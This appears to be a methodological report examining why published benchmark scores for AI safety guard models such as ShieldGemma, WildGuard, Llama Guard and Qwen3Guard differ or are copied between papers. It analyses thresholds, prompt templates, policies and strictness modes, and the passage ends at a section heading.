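Most rows hardly change from one paper to the next, and many are identical to the last decimal place. The big exception is ShieldGemma 2B, whose low scores came up in the first section.

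### The smallest ShieldGemma

In Google's own tests, the 2B model performs about as well as the 9B model. Its F1 is one point higher on ToxicChat and one point lower on OpenAI's dataset, and its AU-PRC is within two points on both. In *GuardReasoner*, it trails the 9B model by more than 60 points on both datasets.

The 2B model caught 3 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and the 9B model caught 85. Of 239 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing chatbots, the 2B model caught 15 and the 9B model caught 123 (own calculation).

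These scores put ShieldGemma 2B last of the 20 systems that the paper ranks across all its tasks, behind OpenAI's moderation service. Google's best-threshold figure for ShieldGemma 2B on OpenAI's set is 81.2, which would have beaten the largest GuardReasoner model's 72.0 there.

The two teams' set-ups could differ in several ways.

A result can fail to reproduce because the tester used a different threshold. ShieldGemma answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a text breaks a rule, and Google turns the probabilities of the two words into a score. A tester who takes the more likely word is using a threshold of 0.5. If the 2B model scores most harmful prompts below 0.5, it misses most of them at that threshold, even if it scores them higher than harmless ones.

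The number of rules may also matter. For every ToxicChat prompt, Zeng and colleagues asked about six types of harm separately and kept the highest probability. But the sample instruction in their paper contains only one rule, against hate speech. A tester who used it unchanged would check every prompt only for hate speech, even a question about making explosives.

ShieldGemma also has separate templates for users' prompts and AI responses. Google ran OpenAI's dataset through the response template with an empty user prompt, because the texts come from web pages and resemble neither prompts nor responses. GuardReasoner lists the same dataset under prompts, so it probably used the prompt template.

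Finally, the test items may differ. Google's paper describes ToxicChat as having 10,000 examples, while the GuardReasoner paper used 2,853. This can't fully explain the gap in scores, because the gap is even larger on OpenAI's set, which both papers list as 1,680 items.

Any explanation also has to account for the 9B model, which did about as well in *GuardReasoner* as in Google's tests. The team presumably ran both sizes the same way, so a wrong template or a different set of items should have hurt both. A threshold of 0.5 could hurt only the smaller model if that model gives lower probabilities. A single rule could also hurt only the smaller model if it applies the rule more literally than the larger one does. A fault such as a damaged download could also have affected only one run.

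Other teams' results suggest that the 2B model does output "Yes" too rarely. *Granite Guardian* (2024), the paper on IBM's guard models, reports the 2B model's performance at a threshold of 0.5 on several datasets pooled together. Precision was 0.88 but recall was only 0.28, for an F1 of 0.42. The AU-PRC was 0.70, so the model ranked the items much better than it classified them at that threshold.

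*Poly-Guard* (2025) includes a test based on the EU's AI Act and reports the false positive rate, the share of safe items that a guard wrongly flags. ShieldGemma 2B had a rate of zero in all 27 categories. The 9B model averaged 10.5% and reached 78% in one category. Given the low recall in IBM's test, the 2B model probably had a rate of zero because it almost never flags anything, although a perfect guard would also have a rate of zero.

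This evidence suggests that the threshold is at least part of the cause, and it makes a simple bug less likely than it would seem from the GuardReasoner scores alone. But the threshold doesn't fully explain those scores. In IBM's test, the model still caught 28% of harmful items at a threshold of 0.5, whereas GuardReasoner reports that the model caught 3% of some of the plainest dangerous requests.

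What the team published isn't enough to establish the cause. Their paper includes the prompts they gave to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and their own guard, but none for ShieldGemma. The team writes only that it used the "original codes of the baselines". A small experiment could probably identify the cause by running the 100 SimpleSafetyTests requests with one rule and then with all six, and recording the probability of "Yes" each time.

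### Guards whose scores do reproduce

A gap of this size is unusual. Three teams have measured how well Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's guard, judges AI responses. One team, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), did so in *DynaGuard*, which introduces a guard that enforces whatever rules its user writes. The table shows F1 scores out of 100.

| Test set | *GuardReasoner* | Hoover and colleagues | *REALGUARD* | Highest minus lowest |
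|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.8 | 0.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 44.4 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 1.4 |
| BeaverTails | 67.8 | 71.3 | 67.7 | 3.6 |
| XSTest | 87.7 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 2.7 |
| WildGuardTest | 70.8 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 0.9 |

The scores all differ slightly, so each team seems to have run the model itself. The scores are close even though the prompt that Hoover and colleagues print for Llama Guard 3 adds their own category to its list of forbidden content.

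WildGuard's scores reproduce even better. On the same five sets, the scores its makers published and the ones these two later teams measured differ by at most about 1.5 points. GuardReasoner's scores also reproduce. Its makers report an average F1 of 81.09 on prompts for their largest model, and the *REALGUARD* team, which was trying to beat it, measured 80.98. Authors who configure a baseline themselves can evidently get an accurate score, even when they would gain from a lower one.

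ShieldGemma's scores on responses vary more. On XSTest, the 9B model scores 73.9 in *GuardReasoner*, while Hoover and colleagues report 60.2 for a ShieldGemma model whose size they don't list. On HarmBench, the figures are 56.4 and 44.1. Some of the difference may be because the two papers tested different model sizes.

But ShieldGemma's scores also varied within Hoover's study. The team ran each guard two to six times per test set with different random seeds. ShieldGemma's F1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the set, while WildGuard's stayed below 2 on the safety sets. With a standard deviation of 11 points, two teams that each ran ShieldGemma once would differ by about 12 points on average (own calculation). That could explain the gap on XSTest, but not a gap of more than 60 points.

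Random word choice alone seems unlikely to produce so much variation. If Hoover's team used the usual 2,000 SafeRLHF items, and chance affected each answer separately, the standard deviation should be at most about 1.5 points (own calculation), but they measured 10.4. Something that affected many answers at once, such as the wording of the rules, probably changed between runs, but the team doesn't report what it was.

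A likely reason for the difference between guards is how much each one leaves the user to decide. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard come with a standard prompt and output their verdict as text. ShieldGemma's users have to choose the rules, decide how to combine several answers, and set a threshold, so two careful teams can in effect test different classifiers.

### How scores travel from paper to paper

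Copying explains the identical rows in the first table more simply than perfect reproducibility does. *GuardReasoner* reports 86 scores on prompts and responses for ten systems that Rao and colleagues had tested for the WildGuard paper the year before, and all 86 match the scores in that paper (own count). They also all end in a zero, such as 61.60, because the WildGuard paper gives only one decimal. *GuardReasoner*'s own measurements usually have a nonzero second decimal, such as 67.92.

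The team almost certainly copied these scores, although it describes replicating the baselines with their original code and doesn't mark which rows came from elsewhere. Copying published results is ordinary practice, and matching digits are not evidence of misconduct. But readers may mistake copied scores for independent measurements. Llama Guard's score of 61.6 on ToxicChat appears in four of the papers in the first table, though it was probably measured only once.

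In a caption, Google's paper credits its competitors' results on public sets to two earlier papers, the Llama Guard paper and a paper by Ghosh and colleagues at NVIDIA on a guard called Aegis. But all ten of the competitors' F1 scores on those sets equal the ones in the WildGuard paper. The two scores for WildGuard can't have come from either credited paper, since both papers appeared before WildGuard existed. Of the papers compared here, the WildGuard paper is the earliest to contain the ten scores, and Rao's team describes running the systems itself.

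*GuardReasoner-VL* also repeats all six of the ShieldGemma 2B prompt scores from *GuardReasoner*, along with their average, 9.38. Its scores for the original GuardReasoner models mostly differ a little from those in *GuardReasoner*, so the team seems to have updated the scores for its own guards and copied the competitors' scores. The low ShieldGemma scores in the two papers should therefore count as a single result.

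At least one set of scores seems to have been copied incorrectly. XSTest consists largely of safe questions that sound dangerous, and Rao and colleagues scored each system twice on responses to it, once for detecting harmful responses and once for detecting refusals. For six systems, the refusal table in *GuardReasoner* contains the scores for detecting harmful responses. It lists Llama Guard at 82.0 instead of 62.9, and Llama Guard 2 at 90.8 instead of 64.1.

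This mistake mostly raises the competitors' scores. GuardReasoner lists WildGuard at 94.7 for refusals, but the WildGuard paper reported 92.8, and *REALGUARD* later measured the same figure. With the correct score, the largest GuardReasoner model would have led WildGuard by 0.44 points in average refusal detection instead of 0.02 (own calculation). The mistake looks accidental, since it weakened GuardReasoner's own result.

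### What copying keeps and what it breaks

A copied score reflects the set-up used by whoever first measured it. If the guard's own developers measured it, as Inan and colleagues did for Llama Guard's published AU-PRC scores, the guard probably ran as intended. Copying also prevents the new authors from configuring the competitor badly, whether accidentally or deliberately, and saves computing time, which matters to a small team comparing its system with 20 others. WildGuard's row suggests that a good measurement can be reproduced later, since the 2026 rerun is within half a point of the 2024 scores on both sets in the first table.

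When a paper copies scores, the numbers in its table may not all have been measured in the same way. *ShieldGemma* lists Llama Guard's scores on OpenAI's set as 0.758 for F1 and 0.847 for AU-PRC. The AU-PRC score comes from Llama Guard's makers. The F1 score matches Rao's run, which appears to have used the guard's ordinary verdicts, although the F1 scores are labelled "optimal" in the heading.

The model version can change too. In the results from Google's researchers, the row labelled "GPT-4" seems to combine two versions of the model. They ran the June 2023 version on their own test sets, but for the public sets they used the scores that Rao and colleagues got from the January 2024 version with a different prompt.

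This affects the paper's claim that the 9B ShieldGemma beats GPT-4 by an average of 6.4 points on the public sets. The GuardReasoner team later ran GPT-4 with their own prompt and got 81.4 on OpenAI's set, where Rao's team had got 70.5. With the GuardReasoner team's two GPT-4 scores in place of Rao's, ShieldGemma's lead would be about 0.1 points (own calculation). Nobody can say which GPT-4 score is right, because each belongs to a particular version and prompt. But a lead that depends on whose scores the authors copied is weak evidence about which system is better.

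Papers that name the same test set may also have used different items from it. The Llama Guard and ShieldGemma papers both describe ToxicChat as having about 10,000 examples, but those descriptions don't specify which examples were scored. *GuardReasoner* and *REALGUARD* used 2,853. *GuardReasoner* lists 1,756 WildGuardTest prompts, and *REALGUARD* lists 1,725.

A different selection can change the F1 even if the guard behaves the same way. The invented guard in the first section had an F1 of 0.73 when 10% of prompts were unsafe. If only 5% were unsafe, its F1 would be 0.61 (own calculation), because the same false alarm rate would produce more false alarms for each unsafe prompt caught.

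Rerunning a few published scores before relying on the rest would catch some of these problems. Hoover and colleagues did this for NVIDIA's NemoGuard and reproduced every score its makers had reported except one, where they got 64.5 instead of 77.5. *GuardReasoner* also reports the higher figure, listing the guard as Aegis Guard 2.0.

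## The prompts and policies given to competing models

When a team reruns a competitor's guard model, the prompt usually includes a list of forbidden content, a question and a required answer format, along with the text to judge. The model's developers chose the list, question and format when they trained it, so a team that rewrites them is testing a somewhat different system.

### Why the prompt is part of the guard

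*ShieldGemma* gives the fixed layout of the queries that Google's researchers used to train their guard model. Each query has an opening instruction, the user's message, one safety rule, and a question that the model must answer with "Yes" or "No". Training made the model more likely to answer "Yes" when a query in this layout contained a violation. Its performance on queries in another layout depends on how well this training generalizes.

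The choice of prompt template affects the accuracy of some guard models much more than others. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports the accuracy of five guards under seven templates, six from guard models and one generic. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, and Granite Guardian's varied by 1.2 points, but ShieldGemma 2B's varied by 20.7 points.

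Giving every guard the same prompt can hurt the performance of some much more than others. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which examines how guards perform when retrieved documents accompany a question, gave all the guards the same instructions apart from some special tokens for Llama Guard 3 and 4. The wording closely follows Llama Guard's own template, so it resembled the prompts the Llama Guard models were trained on, but not those used to train guards with a different layout.

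### Business rules for safety guards

Hoover and colleagues built DynaGuard, a guard for user-written rules. They tested it and its competitors on DynaBench, their own set of 543 conversations. Each conversation comes with a policy of 1 to 91 rules (the median is 10), and the guard has to decide whether the chatbot broke any of them. One policy, for a gym's chatbot, forbids revealing members' appointment times to other users.

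To include existing safety guards, the team had to fit these policies into prompts designed for something else. WildGuard's standard prompt, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, has three questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. Hoover's team kept the layout but changed the first question to whether the request was "applicable to the policy" and the third to whether the response violated it. The team rewrote GuardReasoner's questions similarly. For Llama Guard 3, it kept the 14 categories of harm and added a fifteenth, "Policy Violations", which contained the whole business policy.

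The table shows the average F1 on DynaBench, out of 100, and the standard deviation over six runs.

| System | F1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 1.81 |
| GuardReasoner-8B, no written reasoning | 51.1 | not reported |
| ShieldGemma | 38.2 | 11.91 |
| NemoGuard | 23.7 | 9.22 |
| GuardReasoner-8B, with written reasoning | 22.0 | 1.80 |
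| WildGuard | 20.9 | 18.59 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 5.70 |

WildGuard's standard deviation here is almost as large as its average F1 score of 20.9, whereas it stayed below 2 on the ordinary safety sets. F1 can't be negative, so at least one of the six runs must have scored above 35 (own calculation). The rewritten questions, the long policies or both seem to have made WildGuard's results erratic, and the average doesn't represent a typical run.

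A second team's results help explain the low scores. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard-8B on DynaBench and found a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.25%, which means the model flagged 6 of the 267 conversations that broke a rule and none of the other 276 (own calculation). Qwen3Guard is a safety guard, and most safety guards would not classify a chatbot's giving away a gym member's appointment time as harmful. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 probably scored low for the same reason.

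About half the conversations break a rule, so a guard that rarely flags anything gets a very low F1 score. A program that flagged every conversation would score 65.9 (own calculation), higher than Qwen3-8B and every safety guard in the table. The low scores therefore don't show which safety guards understand business rules better. They mostly reflect how often each guard flagged anything.

Strangely, written reasoning lowered GuardReasoner's score by 29 points, though it raised its average on the six safety sets from 75.1 to 81.5. Its developers trained it on about 127,000 examples of reasoning about harm and refusal, so it may reason about whether content is harmful even when the question is about a company's rules. Reading some of its written reasoning would test this explanation. Hoover and colleagues deserve credit for also reporting the score without reasoning, since the lower score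 alone would have made DynaGuard's lead look more than twice as large.

### The case for testing guards on rules they weren't built for

Users need custom rules. Hoover and colleagues give the example of Air Canada, which was held responsible for refunds its chatbot had wrongly offered. A guard model that checks only for violent or hateful content would not have caught that mistake. A company choosing a guard model to enforce such rules needs to know that WildGuard can't do so, whatever the reason.

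The team also took some care over the baselines. It started from documented prompts, used the generation settings that each guard's makers recommend, ran every system several times, and published the standard deviations and the full prompts. Llama Guard was a fair system to compare against because users can add their own categories to its prompt.

A training experiment in the same paper suggests that awkward prompts aren't the whole explanation. The team trained Qwen3-4B on safety data that they had rewritten as policies, which gave it practice with rules, but it still scored only 33.3 on DynaBench. The same model scored 75.4 after training on DynaBench's own training data, an advantage that DynaGuard also had.

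Hoover's team could have used a stronger set-up for at least one competitor, ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma was trained on one rule at a time, but the team gave it the whole policy in one query. When the team used GPT-4o to label its training conversations, it supplied one rule at a time, because it had found that general models judge single rules best. Splitting the policies for ShieldGemma would have taken about 7,500 queries per run (own calculation), which is feasible for a model of that size. This might have raised ShieldGemma's recall, though it could also have added false alarms. The team could reply that DynaBench is meant to test whether a guard can handle many rules in one pass, and that separate queries would be slow in a live product.

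*SafePyramid* (2026), which introduces a competing benchmark, argues that DynaBench is closer to a test of following instructions, such as "Never use emojis", than a test of applying safety rules. If so, general-purpose models are a more natural comparison for DynaGuard. GPT-4o-mini had the same prompt as DynaGuard and came within 3 points of it, which is more informative than the 52-point gap between DynaGuard and WildGuard.

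DynaGuard has since become a baseline itself. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) introduces a rival guard and tests whether the order of the rules matters. With the rules of another test set in their original order, DynaGuard-8B had an accuracy of 81.65% and GuardReasoner-3B had 60.70%. Reordering the same rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy to 74.23% and raised GuardReasoner's to 67.07%, reducing the gap between them from 21 points to 7.

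They also deleted only the rule that a conversation had broken, which made the conversation acceptable. DynaGuard-8B correctly changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model. DynaGuard therefore seems to rely partly on something other than the rules it is given. This evidence comes from a competitor, but competitors don't always report low scores for DynaGuard. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 77.3 for the 8B model on DynaBench, 4 points above the score its makers published.

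### General-purpose models as competitors

A model such as GPT-4o has no standard safety prompt, so researchers who compare a guard model with it have to write one. Liu and colleagues tried two when they compared GuardReasoner with general models. One told the model to analyse and classify the text, and the other also told it to think step by step. The table shows the average F1 for detecting harmful prompts.

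| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | GuardReasoner-8B's lead, plain / step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.00 | 78.00 | 11.1 / 3.1 |
| GPT-4 | 76.61 | 76.92 | 4.5 / 4.2 |

One added instruction removed almost three quarters of the lead over GPT-4o but barely affected the lead over GPT-4, so a reader can't correct for a plain prompt by adding a fixed number of points to each competing model's score. GPT-4o's gain also varied by test set, from almost 15 points on OpenAI's moderation set to slightly below zero on HarmBench. Some of the gain may not come from better judgement, because Liu's team counted a refusal to answer as a verdict of "harmful". GPT-4o would also have gained if the second prompt made it refuse harmless items less often.

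Liu and colleagues used the stronger version of GPT-4o for the comparison in their abstract, but they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with only one kind of prompt each. Claude averaged 54.3, and the paper doesn't show how much a step-by-step prompt would have reduced Claude's deficit.

In *ShieldGemma*, Google's researchers compared their guard with GPT-4 but did not let GPT-4 reason before giving its verdict. They gave it the prompt they had written for their own guard, which requires the answer to begin with "Yes" or "No" and puts the explanation afterwards. They then calculated GPT-4's score from the probability of the first word. Judging by the table above, this probably hurt GPT-4's results only slightly, but the same method could have hurt GPT-4o's much more.

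Small changes in wording can affect a model's error rates. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested models on about 200 items from each of seven safety sets, asking them to answer (A) for content that should be flagged and (B) for everything else. For four general-purpose models and three of the sets, Hu also tried a reworded instruction and a version with the two letters swapped. Each cell below gives the share of safe items wrongly flagged, then the share of harmful items missed.

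| Model and test set | Original | Reworded | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest | 97% / 0% | 49% / 1% | 33% / 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on XSTest | 21% / 0% | 24% / 0% | 16% / 3% |
| OLMo-2-7B on Ethics | 3% / 80% | 6% / 50% | 73% / 2% |

For Llama on XSTest, these rates correspond to an F1 of 0.67 with the original prompt, 0.80 with the reworded one and 0.84 with the letters swapped (own calculation). OLMo went from missing most immoral actions to flagging most acceptable ones when the letters were swapped. Qwen hardly changed on XSTest. An author who tried only the original prompt would conclude that Llama is useless as a safety filter, and Llama does come last in Hu's main ranking, which uses that prompt.

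Hu also concludes that dedicated guards raise fewer false alarms than general models, with rates of 4% to 19% against an average of 33%. Without Llama, which did poorly, the general models' average would be 23% (own calculation), so the conclusion holds but the difference is smaller.

Larger models are sensitive to wording too. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) examines judges, which are language models that grade whether another model's answers are harmful. When Claude Sonnet judged DeepSeek V3, the share of answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Averaged over the six models tested, the rate varied by 13.4 percentage points across all 12 versions, and by 10.8 points even among versions that differed only in surface wording.

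A single prompt gives a general model a fair score only if it happens to suit that model. Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several prompts and keeping the best, as WildGuard did with GPT-4.

### One harm at a time or one broad policy

ShieldGemma's users have to write part of the prompt because every query must include a rule. Google's method queries the model six times per text, once for each type of harm, and counts the text as unsafe if any of the six probabilities exceeds the threshold.

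Taking the highest of six scores makes a guard flag more texts, both safe and harmful. If each query wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts and the errors were independent, the six together would wrongly flag 11% (own calculation). Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower. A tester who replaces the six queries with one broad rule removes this effect and also gives the model a kind of rule it wasn't trained on. The two methods may therefore need different thresholds.

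Results also depend on which harms the rules cover. *ShieldGemma* uses the definitions of harm from OpenAI's moderation set in its queries for that set, because they differ from Google's and include self-harm. Hu instead ran ShieldGemma 9B through its standard interface. The model wrongly flagged only 3.8% of safe items but missed 50.2% of harmful ones, including most of those in BeaverTails. Hu attributes the BeaverTails misses to the model's policy, which covers four types of harm, while BeaverTails covers many more.

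Both set-ups are realistic. A company that uses ShieldGemma with its standard rules should expect something like Hu's result, and one that writes rules for its own needs may do better. But a paper that reports only one set-up, and calls it just "ShieldGemma", hides a choice of rules that can determine the ranking.

Artificial Analysis wrote a single rule for ShieldGemma 9B under the heading "No Dangerous Content". It covers weapons, crime, fraud, hate, harassment, self-harm and several other harms. The firm notes that the rule covers more than the guard's four advertised categories, which makes the task "broader, not easier". However, the rule doesn't mention sexually explicit content, which is one of the four. If a test set labels a request for such content as unsafe, ShieldGemma could lose a point for correctly applying the rule it was given. Readers can see this problem because Artificial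 Analysis published the rule.

### Four kinds of prompt set-up

Artificial Analysis also sorted the guards it tested into four groups, according to how much of the prompt the tester had to write.

| Set-up | What the tester supplies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Native | Only the text to classify; the guard's own chat template or service does the rest | Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, OpenAI's moderation service |
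| Vendor prompt template | The text, inserted into a prompt that the guard's makers published | WildGuard, two of NVIDIA's Nemotron guards |
| Bring-your-own policy | A safety policy, in the form the guard expects | ShieldGemma 9B, Granite Guardian 4.1, gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Tester's own prompt | The whole instruction | gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, two general-purpose models |

The grouping would be useful in any paper that compares guards, because readers could see which scores depend most on the tester's writing. Artificial Analysis describes the scores in the last group as exploratory. It kept each prompt unchanged across its three test sets and left out hints about any particular set. Google and Meta, by contrast, fitted their guards' policies to the test sets in some of their own comparisons. Scores from the two approaches should carry a note when they appear side by side.

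Guard models grouped under the same label may not have been given equally detailed policies. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard has definitions, nine kinds of violation and six worked examples, while the one for ShieldGemma is two sentences long. The difference is defensible because the firm followed each maker's recommended format, but readers need the full text of both policies to judge it.

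The four groups also don't cover published templates that the tester has altered, so a fifth label, "altered template", would be useful. Hoover and colleagues used such a template when they ran WildGuard on DynaBench. They say in the main text that WildGuard uses the prompt from its model card, and they show the rewritten questions only in the appendix.

Researchers who alter a guard's prompt template can also test the guard on a task it was built for, to show that they are running it correctly. Hoover and colleagues did this with WildGuard, and their scores on ordinary safety sets closely matched those its developers reported. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain WildGuard's score of 20.9 on DynaBench, but the unfamiliar task, the rewritten prompt, or both could.

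## Decision thresholds and strictness settings

Even with the right prompt, a guard can get a misleading score if the tester chooses a decision threshold that makes it too strict or too lenient. Some guards also have ready-made settings, such as a strict or a loose mode, which can have the same effect.

Suppose two guards score the same ten prompts, of which four are unsafe (the scores are invented).

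| Prompt | Truth | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsafe | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Unsafe | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 3 | Safe | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Unsafe | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Safe | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 6 | Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 7 | Safe | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 8 to 10 | Safe | below 0.20 | below 0.03 |

Both guards rank the prompts in the same order, so they have the same AU-PRC. At a threshold of 0.5, guard A flags six prompts, including all four unsafe ones, for an F1 of 0.80. Guard B flags only the highest-ranked prompt, for an F1 of 0.40. Lowering guard B's threshold to 0.08 makes it flag the same six prompts and raises its F1 to 0.80. If guard A's developers ran both guards at 0.5, they could report a 40-point lead that came entirely from the threshold.

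### The best threshold on the test set

Google's researchers avoided this problem for their own guard by reporting its "optimal F1", the highest F1 that any threshold gives on the test set. The caption of the main table in *ShieldGemma* applies that label to the competitors too. But the competitors' scores on public sets came from other papers, and at least one can't be a best-threshold score. The table lists an F1 of 0.254 and an AU-PRC of 0.588 for OpenAI's moderation service on ToxicChat. A precision-recall curve whose highest F1 is 0.254 can't have an area of 0.588 under it (own calculation).

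To see why, let f be the highest F1 anywhere on the curve. Then 2PR/(P+R) ≤ f at every point with precision P and recall R, which rearranges to P(2R − f) ≤ fR. So wherever recall is above f/2, precision is at most fR/(2R − f). Precision also can't exceed 1, which is the tighter limit until recall reaches f/(2 − f).

If the best F1, f, is 0.254, precision could be perfect up to a recall of 0.145, but at most 0.26 at a recall of 0.25, 0.17 at a recall of 0.5, and 0.145 at a recall of 1. The area under these limits is the maximum AU-PRC, f + (f²/2) · ln((2 − f)/f), which is 0.316. By the same formula, an AU-PRC of 0.588 requires a best F1 of at least 0.46.

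The two figures probably come from different runs. The F1 equals the one that WildGuard's makers had measured, while the AU-PRC presumably comes from one of the two earlier papers credited in Google's caption. The F1 of 0.254 also looks like the result of the service's default verdict. LMSYS's *ToxicChat* (2023), which announced the test set, reports that the same service rarely flagged prompts but was usually right when it did, with a precision of 84.3%, a recall of 11.7% and an F1 of 0.206. LMSYS used half of the 10,166 prompts for evaluation, and about 7% of the full set are toxic, so the service would have caught roughly 43 of 365 toxic prompts, with about eight false alarms (own calculation).

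Google's table doesn't show whether the two figures describe the same test items or the same version of the service. If they do, the 9B ShieldGemma's lead in best F1 would be at most 23 points, which is still clear but smaller than the 44 the table suggests. OpenAI now lists its text-only moderation model as legacy and recommends a newer one, so neither figure describes the current service. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* reports tests of a newer model from September 2024, after the ShieldGemma paper came out.

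This check catches only large mismatches. The table's three other pairs of copied F1 and AU-PRC scores, two for Llama Guard and one for OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own set, all pass, but they could still be default scores.

The same formula is more informative when the F1 and AU-PRC come from a single run. In IBM's test of ShieldGemma 2B, the F1 was 0.42 at the default threshold of 0.5, and the AU-PRC was 0.70. The formula implies that the model's best F1 on those items was at least 0.55 (own calculation), at least 13 points higher than at the default threshold.

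The threshold also matters for Google's 4.3-point lead over WildGuard, whose score comes from its yes-or-no answers. The GuardReasoner team's scores for the 9B ShieldGemma were on average 2.5 points below Google's on the same two public sets. If the threshold explains that difference, it accounts for more than half of the lead over WildGuard. Google's researchers treated WildGuard as giving only yes-or-no answers, but anyone who runs it can read the probabilities of its answer words and set a threshold on them.

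*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* lists Google's best-threshold F1 scores for ShieldGemma without labeling them as such. The 9B model scores 69.4 on ToxicChat and 82.1 on OpenAI's set, and the 27B model scores 72.9 and 80.5. These appear in the same columns as scores based on WildGuard's ordinary verdicts, so the comparison favors ShieldGemma, one of Qwen3Guard's competitors.

### The better mode on each test

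Qwen3Guard labels a text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, controversial texts count as unsafe, and in loose mode they count as safe. The Qwen team ran both modes on every test set but used only the better one when calculating the average. The competing guards had one score per set.

The team disclosed this and published the scores for both modes, so readers can recalculate the averages. The table does this for the 8B model. All scores are F1 out of 100, and the two middle columns were calculated for this report. PolyGuard is a multilingual guard model, unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark mentioned earlier.

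| Test sets | Reported average | Strict mode only | Loose mode only | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | PolyGuard, 87.0 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | WildGuard, 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 78.6 | PolyGuard, 68.4 |
| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 85.9 | 85.3 | NemoGuard, 63.0 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 85.0 | 85.0 | 48.8 | PolyGuard, 80.9 |
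| Responses in 17 languages | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | PolyGuard, 74.0 |

On English prompts, Qwen3Guard drops from a 3-point lead to second place when either mode is used throughout. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, falls from 88.1 to 84.7, behind both PolyGuard and WildGuard. Outside English prompts, the 8B model mostly keeps its lead. It would be the best guard in five of the six groups if always used in strict mode, but would do very badly on multilingual prompts if always used in loose mode.

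In an experiment in the same report, all of the gain on English prompts came from choosing the mode afterwards. The Qwen team trained a 4B guard with and without the controversial label. Without it, the guard averaged 85.8 on English prompts. With it, the guard averaged 85.6 in strict mode and 85.1 in loose mode, but 89.4 with the better mode on each set (own calculation).

The Qwen team's defence is that test sets use different definitions of harmful. Aegis, for example, has stricter labels for borderline prompts than OpenAI's moderation set, so a guard with one fixed standard has to do badly on one of them. This is a good reason to offer two modes. The modes' scores on ToxicChat also differ by about 14 points, so a user with a modest number of labelled examples could easily find the better one. But the same argument applies to the competitors, and PolyGuard might also have gained several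 points if the team had set a separate threshold for it on each test set.

*YuFeng-XGuard*, from another team at Alibaba, lists the two Qwen3Guard modes as separate systems. On ten sets of prompts, the 8B Qwen3Guard averages 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode, both again below PolyGuard's 79.4. XGuard leads with 82.8. Using the better mode for each set, Qwen3Guard would average 81.9, and XGuard's lead over it would shrink from 4.7 points to 0.9 (own calculation). On responses, the lead would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.7.

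Listing the modes separately is fair if XGuard's settings are also fixed. XGuard uses a fixed threshold of 0.5 for all prompts and 0.8 for all responses, but the team doesn't explain why it chose a higher threshold for responses. If the team chose 0.8 after seeing the test results, XGuard had some of the same advantage.

### Counting "controversial" as unsafe

An outside tester also has to decide how to count Qwen3Guard's middle label, "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 guards on about 79,000 texts and ranked them by recall. It counted controversial texts as unsafe, then showed how the 4B Qwen3Guard's results would change if they were not. The ranks by precision and F1 and the false-positive rates are this report's own calculations.

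| | Controversial counts as unsafe | Controversial counts as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 84.0% (1st) | 46.8% (10th) |
| Precision | 68.8% (11th) | 89.1% (1st) |
| F1 | 75.6 (2nd) | 61.3 (8th) |
| False-positive rate | 46% | 7% |

One decision about a label moves the same model from tenth to first by recall, and from first to eleventh by precision. Harsh and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that missing harmful content is worse than blocking safe content. That may be true for some users, but recall alone can't measure the trade-off. A product that blocked 46% of its safe messages would be unusable for most purposes. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, because the safe texts here came from a collection of toxic and near-toxic writing.

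Harsh and colleagues describe guards with low recall as dangerously conservative. Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard, which caught 24.9% of unsafe texts with a false-positive rate of about 7%. When controversial texts counted as safe, Qwen3Guard had almost the same false-positive rate and caught 46.8%. Because the two rates are so close, the comparison supports the conclusion that Qwen3Guard does better than GPT-OSS Safeguard on this test.

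The results from Harsh and colleagues don't support Qwen3Guard's first place overall. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard caught 77.3% of unsafe texts with a false-positive rate of 31%. Switching randomly between Qwen3Guard's two strictness settings could produce the same false-positive rate, but would catch only about 70% of unsafe texts (own calculation). A threshold on Qwen3Guard's probabilities might do better than random switching, but Harsh and colleagues didn't test one.

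### Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

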